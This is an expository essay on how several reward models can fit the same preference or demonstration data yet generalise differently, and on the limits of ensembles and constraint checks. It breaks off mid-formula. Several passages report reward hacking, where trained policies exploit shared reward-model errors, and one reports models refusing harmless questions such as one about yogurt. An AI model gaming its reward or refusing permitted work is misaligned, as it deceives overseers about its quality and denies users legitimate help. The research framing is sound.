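# Choosing among reward models that fit the same data: constraints, checks and their limits

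## How several reward models can fit the same data

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each outcome, or to each step on the way to one, with higher numbers meaning better. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, the reward function defines the task. Training adjusts the system's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to earn more reward. An engineer can write the reward for chess in one line, but nobody can do that for driving, folding laundry or answering a medical question. For these tasks, engineers use a reward model, which is a reward function learned from data. It is usually a neural network trained on people's comparisons of one result with another.

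Language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit the same description. The policy is the model's way of responding to a prompt, and the reward model scores the response. Developers can use the scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning, or to pick the highest-scoring of several drafts when the model is in use. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) uses both methods. In either case, an error in the reward model can affect how the language model behaves.

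The data used to fit a reward model rarely determine a single reward function. Two or more candidates may fit the data equally well (underdetermination) but assign very different rewards to outcomes that the data do not include. Anyone who has to use one of them must then choose it for some reason other than fit.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations and from comparisons

Take a delivery robot whose trips earn the reward

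r = d − 0.1m + w·b

where d is the number of parcels delivered, m the minutes spent and b the number of boxes damaged. A parcel is worth one point, and ten minutes of driving cancel it. The weight w is what one damaged box adds to the score or takes from it. Trip X delivers 3 parcels in 20 minutes; trip Y delivers 2 parcels in 5 minutes. Neither of them damaged a box, and nor did any other trip in the training data.

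The older way of learning a reward starts from demonstrations. Reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to behaviour, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes inverse reinforcement learning as the inverse of that mapping. An expert does the task, and the learner looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified the key difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. One of these functions gives zero to everything, so all behaviour is equally good under it.

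Suppose an experienced dispatcher who can choose either X or Y always sends the robot on Y. Let a parcel be worth one point and let the charge per minute be an unknown c. Then X earns 3 − 20c and Y earns 2 − 5c, so Y is at least as good whenever c is at least 1/15, or about 0.067. The dispatcher's habit is consistent with a charge of 0.1 or 50, and it provides no information about w.

For some purposes, the learner does not need the true reward. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assumed a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, as the robot's is, and gave an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert's even though it may never recover the expert's reward function. That result concerns the task the expert demonstrated, so it is less reassuring when someone means to use the reward function in new situations. *Multi-Objective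 Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) states the linear problem as a search for weights whose best policy collects, on average, the same discounted total of each feature as the expert did, and still calls it inherently ill-posed. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) argues that a sensible definition of the problem would ask for the feasible set, meaning all the reward functions consistent with the data, including any that nobody has trained, instead of a single answer.

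The second way of learning a reward starts from comparisons. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) a human overseer looks at two short stretches of behaviour and indicates the better one, and the learner fits a reward function that agrees with these choices. The overseer need not be able to do the task. To connect rewards with choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

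P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability, so a difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. According to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), this has become the default objective for training language models on pairwise preferences.

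For the robot, X earns 3 − 2 = 1 and Y earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The difference is 0.5, and σ(0.5) is 0.62, so raters should prefer Y 62% of the time. This percentage lets us calculate c, which the dispatcher's fixed habit did not. If a parcel is worth one point, a 62% preference for Y means that 15c − 1 = 0.5, so c is 0.1.

This precision depends on the formula being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between two rewards matters, and choices are independent across pairs and don't depend on who the rater is. These assumptions often fail in practice. A pooled 62% preference for Y could come from a hundred raters who all waver, or from sixty-two who always want the quick trip and thirty-eight who always want the extra parcel.

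### Four candidates with the same fit

Suppose four reward models score parcels and minutes the same way but differ in w. The first two columns of scores below are for trips in the training data. Trip Z, which is not in the data, delivers 4 parcels in 20 minutes and damages one box.

| Weight w | Reward of X | Reward of Y | Y preferred to X | Reward of Z | Z preferred to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
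| −2 | 1 | 1.5 | 62% | 0 | 18% |
| −1.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 62% | 0.8 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 62% | 2 | 62% |
| +0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 62% | 2.5 | 73% |

Because b is zero in every training trip, w·b is zero for any w, and the four models make the same prediction about every pair of trips. If raters chose Y over X in 62 cases out of 100, the log-likelihood of those choices is −66.4 under each model. A likelihood test uses the difference between these figures, which is exactly zero. Testing the models on comparisons held out from this data doesn't help, because those trips have no damaged boxes either.

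The training procedure doesn't supply the missing information either. The slope of the loss with respect to w is proportional to the difference in damaged boxes between the two trips of a pair, which is always zero, so plain gradient descent leaves w at its starting value. If the developers add the usual penalty on large weights, w shrinks towards 0, and breaking boxes ends up having no effect on the reward. A w of +0.5 is worse, because a broken box then adds as much reward as five minutes saved. A robot that can choose among X, Y and Z takes Y under the first two candidates and Z under the other two.

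*Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a close parallel in robotics. It compares three recent reward models for robots with the judgments of human evaluators who had watched real robots. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the models ranked 72 to 77% of pairs the same way the humans did. On tool use the figure was 52 to 62%, and guessing would get 50%. In one video from the team's laboratory, a robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the run high rewards. Tian and colleagues attribute this to a lack of failures in the data. Failures are missing because bad runs are slow and dangerous to collect, and because researchers who want expert demonstrations filter them out.

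The diagnosis is plausible, but the three models differ more than it suggests. One was trained on expert runs, but its training data also included artificial failures made by perturbing successful runs. Another is GPT-5, a general-purpose model that was instructed to judge the video but not trained as a robot reward model. If the shortage is the cause in GPT-5's case, it lies in the model's general training data. The robot with the unknown w is a much clearer example than any of these.

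### Rival hypotheses, and what more data can do

Philosophers of science call it contrastive underdetermination when rival hypotheses fit all the available evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The shopper can't have bought six oranges, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Philosophers disagree about how much this problem matters to science. Philip Kitcher responds, in effect, that somebody should produce the rival first, and most of his colleagues agree that the mere possibility of a rival is no reason to suspend belief in a good theory. P. K. Stanford replies that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported just as well. Kitcher's demand is easy to meet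 with learned rewards, since any value of w yields a rival. Stanford's reply applies too, because what matters on some future trip may be something the formula leaves out, such as noise at night.

More data would reduce only some of this ambiguity. Econometricians distinguish statistical imprecision, which comes from having a finite sample and fades as the sample grows, from identification problems, which persist even with an unlimited sample and which only better data can reduce. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, traces these terms to a 1949 paper by Koopmans.

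The robot has both. With 100 comparisons of X and Y, the estimate of the charge per minute has a standard error of about 0.014, on a true value of 0.1. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.0014, but any real number still fits the data as a value of w. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, described the general case, in which models agree wherever there are observations and differ elsewhere. He thought one could judge between them only by assessing how plausible each one is or by gathering a new kind of observation at the points where they differ.

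In the robot example, a trip with a damaged box would be a new kind of observation. Fifty comparisons of Z with Y would yield, on average, 9 votes for Z if w is −2, and 17, 31 or 37 under the other three candidates. That is enough to tell most of the candidates apart, though not with certainty. Whether collecting more data would help depends on why the training data contain no damage. If the robot breaks a box once in ten thousand trips and the operator has recorded only a thousand, the lack of damage is expected, and recording more trips will eventually capture a broken box. But if the operator deletes every failed trip, or runs the robot only on smooth floors, another million trips will not narrow down w any further. Tian and colleagues describe filtering of this second kind.

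Some remaining ambiguity is harmless. As Eisenstein and colleagues note, adding the same constant to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no Bradley–Terry probability, and it doesn't change how those responses rank either. More generally, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) says ambiguity is no problem if all the compatible reward functions lead to the same outcome in the application. All four candidates meet this criterion while the robot chooses only between X and Y, but not once a trip like Z becomes possible. That change is a distribution shift, meaning that the situations met later differ from those in training. The shift can be small. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that two reward functions may differ in only a few situations and still produce considerably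 different behaviour.

Taking the simplest candidate is not a good way to settle the matter. That candidate is presumably w = 0, which drops a term from the formula, and probably no operator would want it. Manski objects more generally to choosing by simplicity. He knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he doubts that simplicity makes for good decisions. Others defend the preference for simplicity, and some argue from statistical learning theory that it is a sound means of learning. Even if they are right about learning in general, a preference for few terms does not take into account what a broken box costs its owner.

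That information has to come from somewhere else, and bringing it in takes four steps. The first is to train a finite pool of candidate reward models or policies that fit the data about equally well, in the hope that they differ where it matters. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with nearly equal accuracy on familiar data can diverge on unfamiliar data. The second step is to state constraints, which are requirements that an acceptable candidate must meet and that do not come from the training data. For the robot, one constraint might be that damaging a box must lower the reward. The third step is to check each candidate against the constraints and remove those that fail. In the robot example, w = 0 and w = +0.5 fail, while w = −2 and w = −1.2 pass. The last step is to decide what to do with the two that remain.

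## What unlimited data would still leave open

Once the operator records trips with damaged boxes, the data constrain the weight w. But some ambiguity comes from the kind of data people provide, and it would remain even with unlimited data about every trip the robot can make. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of this ambiguity each common kind of data leaves. They call a reward function partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well even in the limit of infinite data.

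A data source can be modeled as a function f that maps the true reward function to the data that would result from it. For demonstrations, the output is the expert's policy. For comparisons, it is the probability, for each pair of trips, that a rater prefers one to the other. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ lead to the same data, and no learner can use this source to tell them apart. The feasible set contains every reward function with the same output as the true one.

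The use that someone makes of the reward is a function too. Call it g; it might take a reward function and return the best policy under it. The ambiguity does no harm to this use if, for every pair of reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The same data can therefore be good enough for one use and too ambiguous for another. If a learner first turns the data into an intermediate quantity, such as an estimate of each action's long-run value, and that quantity is too ambiguous for a given use, anything the learner calculates from it will be too.

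### Three changes that data can miss

Skalse and colleagues describe the feasible set by listing the changes to a reward function that leave the data unchanged. They write R(s, a, s′) for the reward the agent receives when action a takes it from state s to state s′. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The simplest change is positive scaling, R′ = cR with c > 0. Doubling every reward doubles the total of every trip, so the best trip stays the best.

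Potential shaping, which dates from 1999, adds a term that depends on where a step begins and ends:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is any function that gives a number to each state and gives 0 to states in which a trip ends. Suppose the robot is at the depot, a bridge is two minutes away, and the customer is two minutes beyond the bridge. With the earlier formula, driving to the bridge earns −0.2, and driving on to deliver one parcel earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be −1 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere. The first step now earns −0.2 − 0.9 = −1.1, and the second earns 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. The discounted total was −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.52 and is now −1.1 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 0.52. It is unchanged because the 1 added at the second step is discounted to 0.9, which offsets the 0.9 subtracted at the first. In general, shaping lowers the total of every trip from a given starting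 state by the same amount, Φ(start), so it doesn't affect which trip is best.

Redistribution over next states applies when an action has more than one possible result. It changes the rewards of the individual results but keeps their average, weighted by probability, the same:

E[R′(s, a, S′)] = E[R(s, a, S′)]

where S′ is the random next state. Suppose that the robot can reach a customer by a smooth road in five minutes or over cobbles in two. The road never damages the box, so it earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The cobbles break the box one time in ten. If w is −2, an intact delivery over the cobbles earns 0.8 and a broken one earns −1.2, which averages 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.6. This is reward A in the table below. Rewards B and C are redistributions of it, and the last column shows what happens if the cobbles get worse and break every second box.

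| Reward | Intact, over cobbles | Broken, over cobbles | Average if 10% break | Average if 50% break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

A broken box doesn't affect the reward under B and increases it under C. As long as 10% of boxes break, the cobbles score 0.6 and the road scores 0.5 under all three.

### What each data source settles

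Demonstrations can't separate A, B and C. An expert who always acts optimally takes the cobbles under all three, and one who makes mistakes takes them equally often under each. A common model of such error-prone experts, Boltzmann rationality, gives better actions a higher probability, using a formula like Bradley–Terry's. With a difference of 0.1 between the routes, this expert takes the cobbles 52% of the time under any of the three rewards.

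Comparisons do separate them, because raters shown one intact and one broken delivery over the cobbles prefer the intact one 88% of the time under A, 50% under B and 27% under C. The table below gives Skalse and colleagues' general results for unlimited data. It leaves out rewards for steps that can't happen or that no trip ever reaches, which no data source fully determines.

| Data source | Scaling | Potential shaping | Redistribution |
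|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, optimal expert | open | open | open |
| Demonstrations, Boltzmann-rational expert | settled | open | open |
| Comparisons of whole trips, Bradley–Terry raters | settled | open if Φ is equal at all starting states | settled |
| Comparisons of any two stretches, Bradley–Terry raters | settled | settled | settled |
| Comparisons of any two stretches, raters who never err | open | settled | settled |

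When the data come from an optimal expert, the reward can differ by more than the three changes. Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in each state the expert visits fits the data equally well.

Raters who sometimes make mistakes are more informative than raters who never do, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two rewards are. Trip Y's reward is 0.5 higher than trip X's, so raters choose Y 62% of the time. Doubling both rewards raises this to 73%, whereas a rater who never errs picks Y every time in both cases. But this only works if the learner knows how noisy the raters are. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the percentages as halving the noise, so if the noise level is unknown, the data can't determine the scale of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. Those results also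 all assume that people choose in the way the learner supposes, which is open to doubt.

### Harmless in one environment, harmful in the next

If the robot will work on the same streets, most of this ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational expert determine the ranking of all policies in the environment where the expert acted. Only scaling, shaping and redistribution preserve this ranking, and they can't change what the robot should do there.

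Demonstrations by an optimal expert are enough to find an optimal policy only if we assume that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time. This assumption rules out the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every action is optimal under that reward and the expert would sometimes take each one. Even then, the demonstrations don't usually determine how the other policies rank. The dispatcher always chose Y over X, which was consistent with a charge of 0.1 or 50 per minute. If we add a third trip that delivers one parcel in six minutes, Y is still the best under both charges. But X beats the new trip by 1 to 0.4 with a charge of 0.1, and loses to it by −997 to −299 with a charge of 50. The ranking of these two trips matters if the robot never quite learns to do Y. Skalse and colleagues similarly point out that reinforcement learning in general often isn't guaranteed to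 find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking.

If the cobbles get worse and the breakage rate rises to 50%, they earn −0.2 on average under A, so the robot should take the road. Under B and C it should stay on the cobbles, where it breaks half the boxes on average. An operator who had learned B from demonstrations would have seen the robot behave perfectly until the cobbles got worse.

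B and C are examples of a general problem. Let x be the reward for an intact delivery over the cobbles and y the reward for a broken one. The demonstrations only require that 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.6. For the average reward at 50% breakage to be L, we also need 0.5x + 0.5y = L, and these two equations have a solution for every L. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's results have different probabilities in the old and new environments, the true reward can be redistributed to give that action any average reward in the new environment. This applies to any data source that doesn't rule out redistribution, which includes every standard way of learning from demonstrations.

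Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem when shaping has not been ruled out. In the bridge example, suppose the robot can also stay at the depot and earn 0. With γ = 0.9, it should go under both the original and the shaped reward. With γ = 0.5, the trip is worth −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 under the original reward but −1.1 + 0.5 × 1.8 = −0.2 under the shaped one, so the robot should go under the original reward and stay under the shaped one.

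Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. If the transition probabilities in the new environment differ from those in the original, even in a single state, the feasible set contains reward functions at distance 1 from each other in the new environment. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

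These are worst cases, and I would not read them as a forecast. The cobbles calculation gives a better idea of how much they matter in practice.

 

If the breakage rate rises from 10% to just 11%, the road becomes the better choice only if a broken box earns at least 10 points less than an intact one. If the operator is sure that every delivery earns between −2 and 2 points, no feasible reward changes the robot's choice until the breakage rate passes about 13%. Knowing the formula helps even more. If an intact delivery over the cobbles must earn 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, only w = −2 gives an average of 0.6, which rules out B and C. A neural network that learns rewards from data has no such formula built in. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of reward functions can avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward lies inside the restricted set.

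### Three failures of summed reward

In the table of data sources, comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour by Bradley–Terry raters determine everything that matters about the reward. That result needs very flexible comparisons, including a single step against no step, and real datasets are narrower. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) study the usual assumption that raters prefer whichever stretch has the higher sum of rewards. They require only that the learned reward have the same optimal policies as the true one, and they find three cases in which even unlimited comparisons can't guarantee this.

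Even comparisons from raters who never err can fail to determine what an agent should do. Suppose an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble that wins some positive amount half the time and loses 10 otherwise. If the win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it, but if the win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. The raters' comparisons are the same in both cases, because they always rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss. Knox and colleagues show with a second example that the problem can arise without chance. An agent can end its task in one step with a reward of −3, or in two steps with equal, less negative rewards. Raters who compare single steps prefer the less negative kind whether its reward is −1 or −2, but two such steps total −2 in the first case, which is better than the one-step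 option, and −4 in the second, which is worse.

Tasks of variable length raise a different problem, which would remain even without noise. Adding a constant c to the reward for every step adds 10c to the total for every ten-step stretch, so comparisons between these stretches can't reveal the constant, even though it can change what the agent should do. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that gets −1 for each step until it reaches a goal, so it should hurry. If 2 is added to every step, the agent gets +1 for each step until it reaches the goal, so it should never go there. The constant is harmless when all trips have the same length. Knox and colleagues write that this problem arose dramatically in their own experiments, and they suspect it partly explains why researchers so often force tasks to have a fixed length. Comparisons between stretches of different lengths would reveal the constant,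 if raters really do add up rewards.

In the last case, each stretch is a single step, so no reward comes later than another and the comparisons carry no information about the discount factor, γ. Raters could establish that driving to the bridge earns −0.2 and that driving on earns 0.8, but the trip is worth making only if γ is above 0.25. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications to language models use stretches of length one. Not knowing γ does little harm while the model makes only one decision, its response to a prompt, but it matters if someone uses the learned reward to plan a series of decisions.

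Knox and colleagues propose assuming instead that raters judge by regret, the amount by which a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best decisions available. In the gamble worth 0.5, such a rater ranks both the win and the loss above playing safe, because taking the gamble was the right decision. If the win is worth only 9, the rater ranks playing safe above both. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind recover the optimal policies in all three cases. Regret also predicted their human subjects' choices better than summed reward did.

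However, the proof assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, which is hard in an unfamiliar task. Summed reward also remained the most common assumption when Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get raters to follow whichever assumption the learner makes. Training raters worked, and rewording the question worked in some settings. But when raters had to apply their training to a new task, they failed to follow one of the assumptions, possibly from fatigue. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between these assumptions largely disappear for single responses from language models.

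### Demonstrations from several environments

Data from a second street can reduce the ambiguity, because a street with 10% breakage gives one equation in x and y and a street with 50% breakage gives another. If a Boltzmann-rational dispatcher works on both streets, we can identify the true reward from the choices on the second, where the dispatcher takes the cobbles 33% of the time under A, 52% under B and 62% under C. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each settles something that the other leaves open. They add that most sources leave similar things open within one environment, so adding environments is the more promising way to get new information.

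Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much an experimenter can learn by choosing the tasks. They split the reward into a known part that belongs to the task, such as a reward for parking a car, and an unknown part that the person brings to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. The experimenter varies the known part and observes when the person's choice changes. Each demonstration shows whether the unknown reward of a state is above or below some value, which halves the remaining range. If that reward lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations locate it to within 0.01, and the search covers all states at once. The scale is also determined, because the known part of the reward supplies a unit. Only a constant added to every state's reward remains unknown, and it does not change which behaviour is best in their setting, where tasks never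 end.

Few operators have this much control. When the operator doesn't choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues can't guarantee that the reward will be identified, because the same task might come up every day. They instead bound the number of mistakes, where a mistake is a policy that falls noticeably short of the best one and prompts the person to demonstrate a better one. For a reward with d unknown components and a tolerance of ε, the bound grows as d² log(d/ε). This is reassuring if mistakes do little harm. But each of the delivery robot's mistakes may break a box, and the bound doesn't cover when mistakes will happen or how bad they will be.

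More environments also don't help if they are alike in the respect that matters. If all the city's cobbles break one box in ten, demonstrations from a thousand streets all yield the same equation. Some ambiguity would remain even with demonstrations at every possible breakage rate, as an example from Skalse and Abate shows. Suppose that the robot can only deliver or do nothing, and that doing nothing has a reward of 0. One reward function gives 1 for an intact delivery and 0.5 for a broken one, and another gives the reverse. The robot should deliver under both, whatever the breakage rate, so an optimal expert's demonstrations would be the same under either. The difference is harmless while these are the only choices, but it could matter if the robot got a second way to deliver.

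### Starting from the intended use

It helps to write down what the reward model is for before judging whether the data are good enough. Skalse's doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), distinguishes two broad purposes. If the aim is only to copy an expert's behaviour, the learned reward doesn't have to capture the expert's true intentions, as long as it helps with the copying. It needs to be as faithful as possible if the aim is to find out what a person values.

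The operator should list which streets the robot will drive on, how often boxes break there, which actions it can take, how trips end and how much delay matters. The operator can then look for two reward functions that fit the data but make different actions best under those conditions. For trips on which no box can break, the four values of w in the previous section give no such pair, so the operator can use any of them. On the worse cobbles, A and B are such a pair, and they show that the data lack raters' comparisons of intact and broken deliveries. If nobody can collect those comparisons, the operator has to supply a constraint or plan for the worst reward in the feasible set.

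A pair like this is easy to find by hand when there are two routes and three rewards, but not when the reward model is a neural network. The usual approach then is to train several models and see where they disagree.

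## Producing candidates that fit equally well but generalise differently

A filter can only remove candidates, so the pool must already contain an acceptable one. The easiest way to get several candidates is to repeat the same training with different random seeds, which are numbers that determine random choices such as the network's starting values and the order of the examples.

For the delivery robot this works badly, because training leaves w at its starting value. Suppose the starting values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. About half of the candidates then have a negative w and meet the constraint that damage must lower the reward. But the robot chooses Y over Z only if w is below −0.5, which has a chance of about 3 in 10 million. Even a pool of 25,000 candidates will almost certainly contain none that stops the robot from breaking the box.

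### What random seeds change

Neural networks can differ in many more ways than a single weight, and Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much seeds matter for them. In 2023 they trained T5, a language model from Google, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the seed, which set the starting values and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging an assistant's replies, and judging whether a summary agrees with its source.

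On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the middle size, accuracy averaged 69.3% on the Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.7 points) and 68.5% on the assistant's replies (standard deviation 0.4 points). But when each model picked the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time, on both tasks and at all sizes.

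If two reward models pick different responses from the same 16, that is weak evidence on its own that they generalise differently, because several of the responses may be about equally good. A model's top picks also got significantly lower scores from models with a different pretraining seed than from models with the same seed, which is stronger evidence. Larger models did not close this gap. The disagreement grew when a language model was trained on one of the reward models by reinforcement learning, especially if the penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour was small.

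Raw scores may not be directly comparable between models, because each model may add its own constant for every prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. Someone who can't retrain the candidates can instead compare the differences between each model's scores for the same prompt.

If the models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should reduce reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high score by exploiting the reward model's errors. On the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues used the largest reward models to choose among summaries, then used a still larger reward model to judge each chosen summary against one from the starting model. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed in their fine-tuning seed, and 90% with five that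 differed in their pretraining seed. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. Google's PaLM 2, which had no such training, also favoured the ensembles, but its judgements showed more reward hacking when the language model was trained by reinforcement learning.

Averaging did not remove all the errors. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant replies were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the post. On the third task, every member of the ensemble led to shorter summaries that left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that a policy can move to responses so unlike the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

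### Cheaper pools

Few developers can afford to pretrain five language models, so candidates often share most of a network. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarises the options. One option puts several small output layers, called heads, on a single network. Another, LoRA, trains a small set of extra weights for each candidate. An earlier comparison found LoRA more effective against reward hacking than separate heads.

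In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) report large disagreements among ten reward models trained on the same data. On each of four test sets, the variance of the ten scores for the same response was above 4 on average, a typical spread of about two points. The score gap between the better and the worse response also varied between models, so their scores differ by more than a constant offset.

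However, these "independently trained" models are ten heads on one copy of Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model. Banerjee and colleagues first trained the whole network on the preference data, then froze it and trained only the heads, which have 2,048 weights each. Fitting such a head is a convex problem, so heads that train for long enough reach the same scores wherever the data determine them. These heads trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of their disagreement may be left over from their random starting values. The heads also can't correct errors in the features they share.

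In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) put 100 heads on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, which adds 0.03% to its size. To make the heads differ, they add the output of a fixed random network to each one. Nothing else in the training encourages the heads to differ, and they warn that the heads may become near-copies of each other. They then give more weight to the heads that agree with a few labelled examples of the intended use.

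In one of their results, accuracy on harmlessness comparisons rose from 50.9% to 57.7% when the examples were about harmlessness, whereas a reward model fine-tuned for harmlessness reached 73.3%. The pool probably contained no head that judged harmlessness well, although there may also have been too few examples to find one.

### Changing the base model

A reward model usually starts as a general language model, and changing this base model makes a difference that changing the seed does not. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 on the same data with the same settings. They then scored every word or word fragment in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement and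 freedom higher, while the Gemma-based ones ranked words about love and relationships higher.

More preference data narrowed the difference, but the two converged only after about 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after that much data. Christian and colleagues found the same leanings in the base models themselves, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the difference tended to grow with size. A developer who trains 25 seeds of Gemma will therefore probably get 25 candidates with the same leanings. The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers, and the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, so it is less clear how much the base model matters for long responses.

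A second reward model can reveal an error that doesn't show in the first one's scores. In an experiment from *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), language models trained mainly for harmlessness refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while a second reward model, not used in training, gave them negative scores.

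Even combining models from different families does not guarantee a reliable reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems and used four models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, to judge its solutions. The reward was the average log-probability that the four gave to "Yes" when asked about a solution. Accuracy on the problems improved at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising. This repeats the 2023 finding with newer and more varied models, although these judges had not been trained on human preferences for this purpose, and one of them was the model being trained.

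### Errors that all candidates share

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward, training on it improves the true reward too, and derives how fast an average of several reward models gets there. The average can only get there if the errors cancel. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when they don't. If J models have errors of the same variance, and the average correlation between the errors of two models is ρ, then averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging this number of independent models:

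J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models is equivalent to averaging 1.7 independent ones, and averaging 25 is equivalent to averaging 1.9. The equivalent number never exceeds 2, however many models are added. Correlation limits a filter in a similar way, even though a filter doesn't average its candidates, because candidates with similar errors tend to pass or fail a constraint together.

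Nobody can find an error that all the candidates share from their scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding some amount to the true quality of a response and subtracting the same amount from every model's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. Suppose five reward models all add half a point for a broken box. Someone has to ask the owner whether they like broken boxes, because the scores would be the same whether the owner likes them and the models are accurate or the owner hates them and the models are wrong.

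The outside judge may make mistakes too, and random noise in its ratings looks exactly like an error that all the candidates share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside judges whose errors are unrelated. They consider the assumption of unrelated errors most credible if the judges work in different ways, for example an exact checker and a separate reward model.

### Training candidates to differ

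A developer can make differences between candidates part of the training objective. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. In the training images, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier that uses only the background is as accurate as one that uses the animal. Ordinary training tends to find the simpler rule, and training an ensemble with different seeds tends to find the same rule again.

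Their method has two stages. The first trains one network with several heads on the labelled images, together with unlabelled images from the situations in which the classifier will work. It minimises

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

The first term is the usual classification loss of each head on the labelled images. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images:

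L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) )

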